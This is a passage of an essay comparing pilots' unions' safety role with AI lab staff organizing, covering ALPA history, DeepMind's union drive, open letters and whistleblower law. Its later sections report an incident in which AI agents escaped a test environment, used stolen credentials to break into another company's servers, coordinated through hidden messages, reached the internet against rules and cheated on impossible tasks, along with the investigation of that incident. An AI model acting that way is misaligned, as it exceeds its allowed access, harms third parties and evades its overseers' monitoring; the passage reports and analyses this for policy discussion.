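The federations submitted their paper on eMCO as an information paper, recording their views without requesting a decision, so the Assembly didn't settle the matter. Ron Hay, IFALPA's president, expected the idea to return through ICAO's panels and working groups, where fewer people would notice it. There is no public sign that ICAO adopted a standard for reduced crews in 2026. If a panel took up a proposal now, the proposal would probably take about two years to become a standard.

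The smart cockpit may be a harder test for the unions. A device that detects when a pilot has passed out would be useful on a flight with two pilots, but it would also remove one of the best arguments for having the second. ALPA says it will oppose any concept that "nudges" aircraft design toward reduced crews while safety gaps remain. If it opposes alarms that could save its own members on those grounds, regulators will have good reason to trust it less.

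## When safety and members' interests coincide: crew size, retirement age and the 1,500-hour rule

ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) presents the second pilot as key to safety, but the second pilot's seat is also a union member's job.

Outsiders can't observe a union's motives, and people often sincerely believe what suits them. More useful tests are whether the union holds its position when doing so hurts its members, whether people with no stake in the outcome agree, and whether the position changes when members' interests do. ALPA's long campaign for a third person in the cockpit is a good case for these tests because the dispute is over and a government panel examined the evidence.

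### The fight over the third seat

Nick Komons, the FAA's historian, described the dispute in FAA World (1981), the agency's employee magazine. The FAA had taken a side by then, so his account isn't neutral, but he also criticized the government's part in it.

After the Second World War, airlines introduced large four-engine aircraft with much more complicated cockpits. The DC-6 had 445 items that needed the pilots' attention, compared with 188 in the older DC-3. Pilots, with ALPA's support, asked for a flight engineer to take over some of the mechanical work. In 1948, after a series of fatal crashes, the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds.

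The rule fit the problem poorly. It didn't automatically cover the 73,000-pound DC-4, the aircraft in most of the crashes, but it covered the DC-6, which had no flight engineer's station. American Airlines complained that an engineer would have nothing to do there, and the CAB replied that he would provide an extra pair of eyes.

The CAB also didn't say whether a flight engineer should be a pilot or a mechanic. Most airlines chose mechanics, but ALPA wouldn't admit them, so many joined a rival union, the Flight Engineers' International Association. Relations became so bitter at one airline that chalk marks on the cockpit floor showed who was responsible for what. When the engineers' union struck United in 1955, the airline replaced the strikers with ALPA members and broke the strike after 51 days.

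A Boeing 707 or Douglas DC-8 could do the work of three DC-7s or five DC-6s without needing more pilots in the cockpit, so pilots feared for their jobs and the third cockpit seat became more valuable to them. In 1956, shortly before the jets arrived, ALPA opened its membership to all flight engineers and demanded a qualified pilot at every station in a jet cockpit. It argued that jets needed closer coordination among the crew, and that a third pilot could replace a colleague in an emergency. The choice between a pilot and a mechanic-engineer also affected pay. Time reported that pilots earned up to $22,000 a year and mechanic-engineers up to $12,000.

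The timing suggests that jobs mattered a great deal to the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), but its position had some outside support. According to ALPA, a presidential board recommended in 1958 that everyone in the cockpit of Eastern's jets be a qualified pilot. In 1961 a second presidential commission, chaired by Nathan Feinsinger, recommended merging the two unions because it thought having both in the cockpit endangered safety as well as labor peace.

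American Airlines gave the third seat to its mechanics and then, to avoid a pilots' strike, agreed to carry a third pilot as a fourth crew member. This pilot, nicknamed the "featherbird", sat in the observer's seat on full pay. Other airlines made similar deals, and they needed nearly six years to get rid of the extra pilot. The job is hard to defend on safety grounds, since the aircraft already had an engineer and the extra pilot had no meaningful duties.

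In 1963 the leaders of American Airlines' pilots refused to negotiate for pilot-qualified flight engineers. ALPA's executive board tried to remove them as the pilots' bargaining agent, and they left to form the Allied Pilots Association (APA). According to the foreword to Hopkins's history of ALPA, the defection almost wrecked ALPA.

ALPA had therefore lost a great deal by holding its position, but by the end of the dispute it controlled the third seat at all but four US airlines. A union that cared only about jobs might have accepted the same loss for that gain, so the loss is weak evidence that safety was ALPA's motive.

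### The three-pilot policy

In 1965 the FAA dropped the weight rule and began setting crew size by each aircraft type's workload. It approved two small jets, the DC-9 and the BAC-111, for two pilots. The following year ALPA amended its constitution to require three pilots on all new types of jet, except longer versions of the twin-engine jets the FAA had already approved.

The Boeing 737 was the policy's first target. The second part of Komons's history, in FAA World (1981), explains that the FAA approved the 737 for two pilots in December 1967, but labor arbitrators temporarily put a third pilot aboard at six airlines. The third pilot sat in a jumpseat that an FAA inspector could claim without notice, so the airline couldn't give him any essential duties.

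An arbitrator let Aloha Airlines drop the third pilot. Piedmont's pilots accepted two-pilot crews in return for higher pay and shorter working hours, and Frontier made a similar bargain. Wien's pilots struck for 21 months before they agreed to fly without a third pilot.

The pilots at Wien clearly cared about having a third pilot, whatever their reason. The deal at Piedmont is more revealing, because its pilots would have been unlikely to accept two-pilot crews in exchange for more money if they had thought them dangerous. They could reasonably have believed that a third pilot helped a little and that shorter hours would help more, but in that case ALPA was wrong to treat three pilots as a fixed requirement.

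In May 1974 ALPA's executive board ruled that a new version of the DC-9, 29 feet longer than the original, needed three pilots. That November the larger board of directors, led by pilots who flew the DC-9, reversed the decision. The directors then demanded three pilots on every jet that the FAA approved from 1975 onward, including longer versions of existing jets.

The DC-9 pilots may have known from experience that two people could manage the work. They may also have worried that a third salary would discourage their airlines from buying the new model. Either way, ALPA's policy now depended on when the FAA had approved an aircraft, which has little to do with how hard it is to fly.

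### The 1981 task force

The argument peaked over another version of the DC-9, the DC-9-80, which the FAA approved for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA argued that three pilots were safer than two, without claiming that two were unsafe. Its president, John O'Donnell, compared the third pilot to the backup systems that engineers build into aircraft.

By one estimate, carrying a backup pilot in the third seat cost an airline $200,000 a year for each aircraft, and keeping one aircraft fully in use took four crews. In a fleet of 50 aircraft, the third seat would therefore provide about 200 jobs and cost about $10 million a year.

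The dispute went to a three-member task force. The government had named it after ALPA agreed to call off its 1981 walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. The members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater of NASA; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. McLucas's old job gave him some connection to the dispute, but most of the panel's experts came from NASA and the Air Force. The panel held ten days of public hearings, and its members observed dozens of flights from the cockpit.

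In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) concluded unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety didn't justify adding a third. They thought the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

The FAA had published figures showing a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews. The panel found that the agency had applied its own rules for excluding irrelevant accidents inconsistently. When the panel applied them properly, it removed another 50 accidents, and the difference was no longer significant.

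Boeing and ALPA each produced statistics that supported what they already wanted. Boeing claimed that two-person crews had a better record, but the panel saw no sign that crew size had mattered in most of the accidents. ALPA reached the opposite result by including some turboprops among the two-person aircraft, although those turboprops had a higher rate of crew-related accidents than two-person jets.

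The panel then did its own count of 230 accidents to scheduled US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them, labeled "crew-related" in the table.

| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
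| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in all accidents per departure was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s explained most of it. The panel concluded that the accident record didn't show either crew size to be safer.

Some evidence did support ALPA. Reports to NASA's ASRS suggested that two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. The third crew member was the first to see the other aircraft in 37% of the near collisions that three-person crews reported and had noticed in time to avoid. But in FAA data, three-person crews reported more near collisions, about 25 per million departures compared with 15 for two-person crews.

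All of these reports were voluntary, and the panel often had to guess the size of the crew from the description in an ASRS report, so it was right not to base a decision on them. Still, the lack of a clear difference in accidents doesn't prove that a third pilot was useless, because accidents were already so rare that a small benefit would be very hard to detect.

The panel also noticed that pilots tended to favor the crew size they were used to. Those who had long flown in crews of three doubted that two were as safe, while those used to crews of two saw no difference. APA took a position between the two sides. Pilots' experience was a poor guide to crew size, though it is valuable evidence about what happens in a cockpit.

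McLucas and colleagues acknowledged that both sides had economic interests but thought both were sincere about safety. They also wrote that ALPA had "performed a public service" by raising its concerns.

### What happened after the ruling

President Reagan had set up the task force on the understanding that ALPA would accept its recommendations, and in 1982 the union's board of directors voted to do so. The vote is the best evidence in the dispute that ALPA took the safety question seriously, because the union let outsiders decide and gave up jobs when they decided against it. But the union also had few good alternatives, since airlines could ask a court to stop another walkout.

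The ruling made it harder to justify the three-person crews that unions had already won. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* reports that United flew its 737s with three crew members until 1981. Eastern, the 757's launch customer, had also agreed under union pressure to keep a third crew member on that aircraft.

ALPA regards its larger role in aircraft certification after 1981 as compensation for this defeat, but the panel had recommended that the FAA consider adding airline pilots to its certification teams.

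The panel also proposed other ways to deal with problems ALPA had raised. Instead of adding a crew member to handle distractions, airlines could keep cabin problems and unnecessary radio messages away from the cockpit. They could also train pilots to recognize when a colleague had become subtly incapacitated.

The later record supports the panel. Two-pilot jets became normal, and US passenger airlines relied on them for nearly 16 years after the Colgan crash without an accident as deadly. Airlines can therefore achieve a very good safety record with two pilots, though the record doesn't show what a third would have added, because aircraft, training and air traffic control had improved too.

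Technology also took over part of the third pilot's job. In 1987 the FAA required passenger aircraft to carry equipment that warns of a possible collision. ALPA, which had campaigned for such a system since 1970, wrote in 2011 that no airliner had been in a midair collision in US airspace since the equipment was introduced. The union was right to worry that two pilots might not see other aircraft in time, but a third pilot wasn't the best solution.

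### Retirement age

A third pilot created jobs without taking any from other members. A compulsory retirement age is different, because it divides a union's membership.

In December 2007 Congress raised the mandatory retirement age for airline pilots from 60 to 65. That gave captains near the top of the seniority list up to five more years at their highest pay. At Allegiant's 2026 rate of $320 an hour, a captain who flies 800 hours a year would earn about $1.3 million over five years. But while those captains stay, the pilots below them wait longer for promotion, better schedules and larger aircraft.

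A union's position on retirement may therefore depend on which group of members has more influence. If that position changes, outsiders should ask whether the medical evidence has changed or only the members' interests. Many members will lose something whichever side the union takes, so objections from some of them are weak evidence of whether it is sincere.

Good independent evidence is also hard to get. A country that makes every airline pilot retire at 65 has no airline accident record for pilots aged 66. Pilots flying at 64 have passed years of medical examinations, so they may be healthier than others their age. Researchers can measure how often older pilots fall ill and how well they perform in simulators, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a pilots' union has no special expertise in that decision.

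### The 1,500-hour rule

The 2010 law that followed the Colgan crash also required first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, the license that captains already needed, or a restricted version of it. The full certificate generally requires 1,500 hours of flying. Under FAA rules that took effect in August 2013, pilots who trained in the military or at an accredited aviation college can qualify for the restricted version with fewer hours, in some cases as few as 750.

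The 1,500-hour rule places very little burden on existing airline pilots once they hold the certificate. Newcomers need more time and often more money before an airline can hire them, and airlines have fewer candidates to choose from. That should help current pilots bargain for better pay. The Air Line Pilots Association is fairly open about the benefit, writing that the law puts "greater value" into its members' certificates.

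The rule was also only loosely related to the accident that prompted it. Colgan's captain responded wrongly to a stall warning, and captains already had to meet the 1,500-hour standard. A more experienced first officer might sometimes correct such a mistake, but a pilot can build up hundreds of hours in a small aircraft in good weather without learning much about how an airliner stalls.

ALPA supported other reforms that addressed the Colgan captain's mistake more directly. In 2012 the FAA published guidance on training pilots to handle stalls. The next year it required airlines to teach recovery from full stalls and other violent upsets, and in 2016 it set standards to make simulators realistic enough for this training. These changes didn't restrict entry to the profession, so ALPA's support for them is easier to trust.

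The 1,500-hour rule has some independent support. In 1981 McLucas and colleagues recommended that first officers hold the same certificate as captains. They obviously weren't trying to please the union, because the same report rejected ALPA's case for a third pilot. But the certificate also requires tests of knowledge and skill, so their recommendation isn't evidence that 1,500 is the right number of hours.

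ALPA also supported giving military and college-trained pilots credit toward the 1,500-hour requirement. This suggests it believed that the quality of training mattered as well as the hours, because a union that wanted only to keep newcomers out would have had a reason to oppose the credit.

Airlines that want to relax the rule would benefit from the change, because a larger supply of pilots would make hiring easier and probably cheaper. In 2015 ALPA held a conference on what it called the perceived "pilot shortage". A shortage, if there is one, strengthens both the airlines' argument for relaxing the rule and the union's bargaining position on pay. ALPA campaigned on the 2018 law that renewed the FAA's powers, and Congress did not change the requirements for first officers.

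The rule's effect on safety is very hard to measure because the rule came into force five months before Part 117's new limits on working hours, and the FAA introduced the stall-training requirements in the same year. Nobody can confidently say which of these changes caused any later improvement.

Requiring first officers to hold the full certificate seems reasonable. The case for exactly 1,500 hours is weaker, and ALPA's opinion of that number should count for less than its advice on how to train pilots.

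### Safety terms in pilot contracts

Federal rules set a minimum, and a union can negotiate for more. The FAA required two pilots on the 737, and ALPA won a third through arbitration. Because the third pilot was a contract term, airlines could offer something in exchange for dropping him, as Piedmont did with higher pay and shorter hours.

Such trades aren't necessarily bad for passengers. A rested crew of two may be safer than a tired crew of three, and pilots probably know more than a regulator about which protection matters most at their airline. But passengers take no part in the bargaining, so nothing stops the union and the airline from trading a useful safety term for money.

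Unions can also use contracts and other agreements to introduce an idea before a government requires it. In 2002 and 2003 ALPA worked with the Canadian airline Air Transat on a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. As a key part of it, the airline agreed not to punish pilots for what they reported. In 2005 Canada began requiring airlines to have such systems, including nonpunitive reporting. This account comes from ALPA, which had lobbied for the regulation, but the Air Transat agreement gave regulators a working example to examine.

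Unions can also use their cooperation as leverage with regulators. Around 2000, ALPA's board of directors threatened that in 2002 it would end every flight-data monitoring program (FOQA) involving its pilots, presumably to get better legal protection for the data. An FAA rule on the use of the data took effect in November 2001, and the number of programs then grew.

The threat risked a useful safety program, but it wasn't a disguised pay demand. If ALPA had offered to keep the programs running in return for a raise, the threat would have been much harder to defend, and airlines would have had reason to suspect the union's other safety demands too, as they do when a union presents a slowdown as a safety campaign.

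## How AI lab staff have organized: Google DeepMind and the US labs

ALPA's first big fight was about pay, and it built up its safety work over decades. Employees of AI companies have mostly organized over the harm their technology might do to other people. The main efforts are at the frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

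### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Before Google's staff tried to unionize, they protested, with mixed results. In 2019 Google withdrew from Maven, a US military project, after employees objected. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. One DeepMind employee, quoted in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), said management had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each and given "non-answers" at staff meetings.

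In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to seek recognition. A recognized union is one that the employer bargains with on behalf of a defined group of staff. The CWU and a larger general union, Unite, wrote jointly to the head of Google UK and gave the company ten working days to respond. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the employees hoped theirs would be the first frontier AI lab in the world to unionize. They wanted Google to:

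- stop Israel and the US military from using its AI;
- restore a commitment, which it had dropped in 2025, not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools;
- create an independent body to oversee ethics;
- let individual employees refuse to work on projects for moral reasons.

The 98% includes only votes from people who had already joined the CWU, and the union's press release didn't include how many members there were. Fortune (2026) pointed out that DeepMind's staff in general had not voted. The reported size of the group varies from about 1,000 people in May to 1,200 in December. The CWU's figure was "over 1,000", which fits either number.

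The oversight body is the demand closest to a standing safety function. It could resemble the FAA committees that ALPA sits on, but only if it included employees and could examine projects before Google released them. In its release, the union asked for an independent body but did not specify either condition.

The right to refuse would give AI lab staff less power than it gives pilots. A captain who declines to sign for a flight can hold the aircraft at the gate, but when an engineer declines to work on a military project, the project continues with somebody else. The right would protect the engineer's conscience, which is worth something, but it would stop a project only if many people used it.

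### Recognition and what it would cover

On May 19, Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered to talk through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service, as the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) announced the next day. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could agree to extend. Without an extension, it would have closed in mid-June.

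If such talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can force an employer to recognize a union. They have to persuade the committee that most of the staff concerned want a union. Unite the Union collects signatures for that purpose through its *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* and promises not to give Google the names.

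The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), dated November 21, concerns an earlier joint application by the same two unions over Google UK. The application evidently didn't lead to recognition, because DeepMind's spokesperson said in May 2026 that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognized union.

DeepMind's staff hadn't voted by December 1. Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that an election was coming soon and that the union would win the right to negotiate if more people voted yes than no. The organizers hoped for a turnout of more than half. Steinhorn's newsletter is sympathetic to the union, and the employees she interviewed supported it.

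Winning the vote may not get the staff most of what they want. By her account, management holds that employees can negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* likewise reported that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be outside collective bargaining.

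This is hard to dismiss as a management tactic, because the unions themselves asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The employees are using a legal procedure designed for disputes over those terms to pursue a dispute over military work. Pilots' hours affect safety, whereas a DeepMind researcher's holiday allowance has little to do with how an army uses Gemini. Google could still choose to discuss military work with a recognized union, but staff would then depend on their bargaining power rather than on the recognition procedure.

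DeepMind's researchers may have quite a lot of leverage because they are hard to replace, and Steinhorn reports that the company worries about losing them. Some have discussed a "research strike", in which they would stop work that significantly improves products such as Gemini but continue the rest of their jobs. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who supported the union before she resigned over Google's military work, thought AI companies couldn't withstand a strike but said one wasn't close.

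A recognized union at DeepMind would already have technical experts as members, while ALPA had to hire engineers and train volunteers. But recognition to bargain over pay and hours wouldn't entitle those experts to investigate an incident for the union or see the results of a safety test. So far the union drive has given staff a way to speak as a group and possibly to threaten a strike.

Elsewhere in Google's British business, a third union, Prospect, has gained the more modest right to hold meetings in Google's offices and contact employees who aren't members, as Kelly (2026) reported on November 3 in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, a UA.News article relaying the Guardian, adds that the agreement excludes DeepMind and that Google said it signed to comply with a new employment law. Prospect has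 a similar agreement with Meta. These agreements let a union recruit but don't oblige the company to bargain with it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

American lab employees have relied more on open letters. Thirteen people, including current and former staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned in June 2024 that AI systems could become autonomous and cause many deaths. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that the signatories asked companies to lift nondisclosure agreements and let workers raise concerns anonymously.

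In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own for long periods, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. On July 28, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a much larger letter that more than 1,100 people signed, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

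According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked for the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, not for a slowdown now.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also lists OpenAI's head of safety and quotes Anthropic's endorsement of the petition. These senior names made the letter harder for the government to ignore and made signing safer for junior staff. But a letter that the chief executive has signed is weak evidence of whether employees would oppose their employer.

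Signing the letter gave no one a continuing role. The signatories said they hoped to contribute to government-led work, but the letter didn't give them a seat on any rule-writing body or the right to examine an incident. ALPA's postcards about broken equipment were a comparable tactic, but ALPA then had a project team to go through the equipment lists with the FAA.

### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

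On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), The Irish Times' reprint of a New York Times article, described employees at the big labs discussing what to do next in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some urged their executives to pause development. Two people said colleagues joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed.

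Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use the leverage this gave them.

The coalition, which is not a union, is better understood as a way for employees to coordinate what they say and do. Behncke's "key men" were doing roughly the same before any ALPA members were bargaining with the airlines. The coalition's public aims don't include having its own investigators or access to the labs' incident records. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supports the organizers, reports that the coalition is helping interested employees and looking into other ways to organize.

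The law is more favorable to AI staff than it was to pilots in one respect. Most private-sector employees in the United States come under the National Labor Relations Act rather than the Railway Labor Act, so they can strike without first going through years of mediation. According to the blog, two or more employees who act together over their working conditions have some protection even without a formal union. A company can't fire them for belonging to the group, planning demands together or striking over workplace conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements during a strike.

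That protection covers only workplace issues. Safety team staffing levels might count, but a general objection to building more powerful AI probably wouldn't, and employees who went on strike over it could lose their jobs. The blog argues that this hardly matters because top researchers are so difficult to replace. That may be true of a few dozen top researchers acting together, but it's much less reassuring for a junior engineer.

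The organizers the blog describes don't expect to seek official recognition. An official union could make the company negotiate in good faith, but the law would restrict its campaigning on issues other than working conditions. American tech workers also have little experience with unions. Steinhorn cites government figures showing that 3.7% of people in computer and mathematical occupations are unionized, compared with 10% in other industries. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) profiles a Google product manager who became an organizer for a different group, the Tech Workers Coalition, because of how Israel was using Google's technology.

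### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some lab employees already do work like that of a union accident investigator, but for their employer. They can easily lose the access this work requires, as three OpenAI researchers did.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang the week before. All three worked on safety or on making AI models follow human intentions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, states that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had let METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack.

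Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. In his posts, which appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he theorized that he was fired because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

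OpenAI gave a different account, saying an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a breach of trust that went beyond what they described in their public letter. In its full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the letter that advanced models should be kept monitorable, and that it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors. But the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't specify what the researchers had disclosed.

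Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Astral Codex Ten says the accusations "now seem to be false", but it gives no evidence, and its author wants AI staff to organize. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't discuss. The NTSB also punishes parties that release information from an investigation, so a rule against sharing sensitive material isn't suspicious in itself.

The important difference from the NTSB's system is who enforces the rule. When the NTSB removed the UPS pilots' union from the Birmingham investigation, it published its reasons and removed the employer too. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, also decided whether its investigators had said too much. The researchers had technical knowledge and access to the incident, but OpenAI controlled their access and their jobs.

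The three warned in their letter that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff who don't know what the researchers did wrong can't easily tell which conversations with outsiders are safe.

### Whistleblower law

British law gives DeepMind's staff some protection if they report wrongdoing. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract can't stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains that a disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes the information is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety.

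In October 2026 it emerged that some DeepMind contracts banned employees for life from criticizing Google. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had resigned that month, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024 and said it contained no exception for protected disclosures. Section 43J would override the clause for such disclosures. It might not protect a researcher who simply thinks Google is moving too fast, since that is an opinion and may not reveal any failure. One employee suspected that an unenforceable ban was meant to intimidate people.

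On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. By November 3 Google had removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new employees but not from existing ones. Steinhorn reported in December that Google was looking into changing those too.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

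The California law protects fewer people than AIR21 does in aviation, because it covers only staff with particular safety duties. It also doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so a researcher who took a concern to METR would need some other protection or the company's permission.

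## Whether AI lab staff could hold a comparable safety role

Government helped create the conditions that made the safety role of pilots' unions possible. Congress set up an independent accident investigator, and federal regulators license pilots and give captains authority over their flights. Staff at AI labs have few of these advantages. They could win some in a contract with their employer, but others would require a law.

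| What pilots have | Do AI lab staff have it? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Personal exposure to the danger | Mostly no | Neither a contract nor a law can supply it |
| A license and legal authority to refuse | No | A contract for personal refusal, a law for power to stop a release |
| Protection from dismissal | In part | A contract, plus a law for reports to outsiders |
| Experts paid from dues | They have the expertise but not the organization | Staff could arrange it themselves |
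| An independent investigator that admits unions | No | A law |
| Immunity for people who report mistakes | No | A contract inside one company, a law for an outside system |
| One regulator that binds all competitors | Not in the United States | A law, and a treaty to cover foreign labs |

Pilots can die in the accidents they try to prevent, but nobody at an AI lab gets hurt when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers. Some researchers fear catastrophes that would kill lab staff too, but the staff have no more to lose than anyone else. This helps their credibility in one way. When DeepMind's staff ask Google to give up military work, they gain nothing in pay or personal safety, so outsiders have less reason to suspect a disguised labor demand.

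An airline captain can stop a whole flight, which is more power than an engineer would have under a contract that let them decline a project. To give an AI employee similar power, a law would have to require that person's signature before a company releases a model or starts a risky test, and bar the company from replacing them for refusing. The law would also have to define which step in a lab's work corresponds to a flight's departure. An airliner leaves the gate once per flight, while a lab may run tens of thousands of agents in a single experiment, so the release of a model is probably the easiest point to control.

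Protection from dismissal would be easier to get. Union contracts commonly require an employer to have a good reason for firing someone and let an arbitrator review the decision. An arbitrator could have privately reviewed OpenAI's evidence against the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026. The researchers' colleagues might then have learned which rule, if any, the three had broken, without the company publishing its secrets.

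Paying for experts should be easy. If 1,000 lab employees each paid $3,000 a year in dues, they would raise $3 million a year. But ALPA's experts are useful partly because the NTSB lets them see the evidence, and lab employees couldn't get that kind of access just by paying dues.

An AI researcher has no license to lose, so the main threat to one who reports a mistake comes from the employer. A lab could promise not to punish staff for reporting honest mistakes, as airlines do under ASAP. An outside reporting system like NASA's would be harder to set up, because useful reports would often contain trade secrets and staff would need a law that let them send such reports.

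AI labs have no common regulator, which limits what any contract can achieve. If staff at one lab won longer safety tests, its competitors could still release their models sooner.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking skills, and OpenAI didn't realize they were responsible until about a week later.

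Hugging Face examined its own systems and published the results on July 29. OpenAI also investigated itself, with advice from the security company CrowdStrike. State attorneys general didn't need either company's permission to investigate. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and others asked it to preserve documents. But prosecutors mainly want to know whether anyone broke the law, so a company has good reason to be careful about what it tells them.

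METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI (2026) announced in July that their assessment would inform its own technical report. Three researchers from the two groups worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes in unusual detail the terms they worked under.

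OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which dealt with what the agents did and why, whether the agents cooperated, and whether they hid their actions. The investigators didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate.

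OpenAI asked for one of the seven questions, which was whether the test had contributed to the agents' behavior. An outside group had designed the test, and some of its tasks were impossible to solve as intended. The question was reasonable, and the investigators agreed that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. But it was also the question most likely to shift some blame away from OpenAI, much as Boeing had an interest in asking how the pilots of USAir Flight 427 had used the rudder pedals.

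The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth an estimated $400,000. The records were so long that the investigators had to have AI read much of them, and the model they used had taken part in the intrusion. They couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the report, though the investigators said nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

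OpenAI gave the investigators more access than it had to. It had planned on a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they found gaps in the data. It also gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, though most were missing a small part of the agents' activity. Nine of its researchers talked to the investigators in some depth.

Still, Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgment as they drafted and edited the report, though they stood by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator doesn't have this worry, because an airline can't refuse a crash investigation.

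### What a staff body could have added

Suppose an independent board had run the investigation and admitted an organization of OpenAI's staff as a party, as the NTSB admits pilots' unions.

The organization's most useful contribution would probably have concerned the weeks before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before restarting the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the leaders who handled the July problem hadn't known about the message board or understood how much the agents' communication mattered.

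This resembles the failure before the crash of TWA Flight 514, when United warned its own pilots about a confusing approach but the warning didn't reach other airlines. At OpenAI, the warning didn't reach everyone who needed it even within the company. A staff representative could have asked who had seen what in May, whom they told, and whether the people on call on June 27 felt free to stop an important test. METR and Redwood couldn't pursue such questions very far because OpenAI's detection and response were outside their scope.

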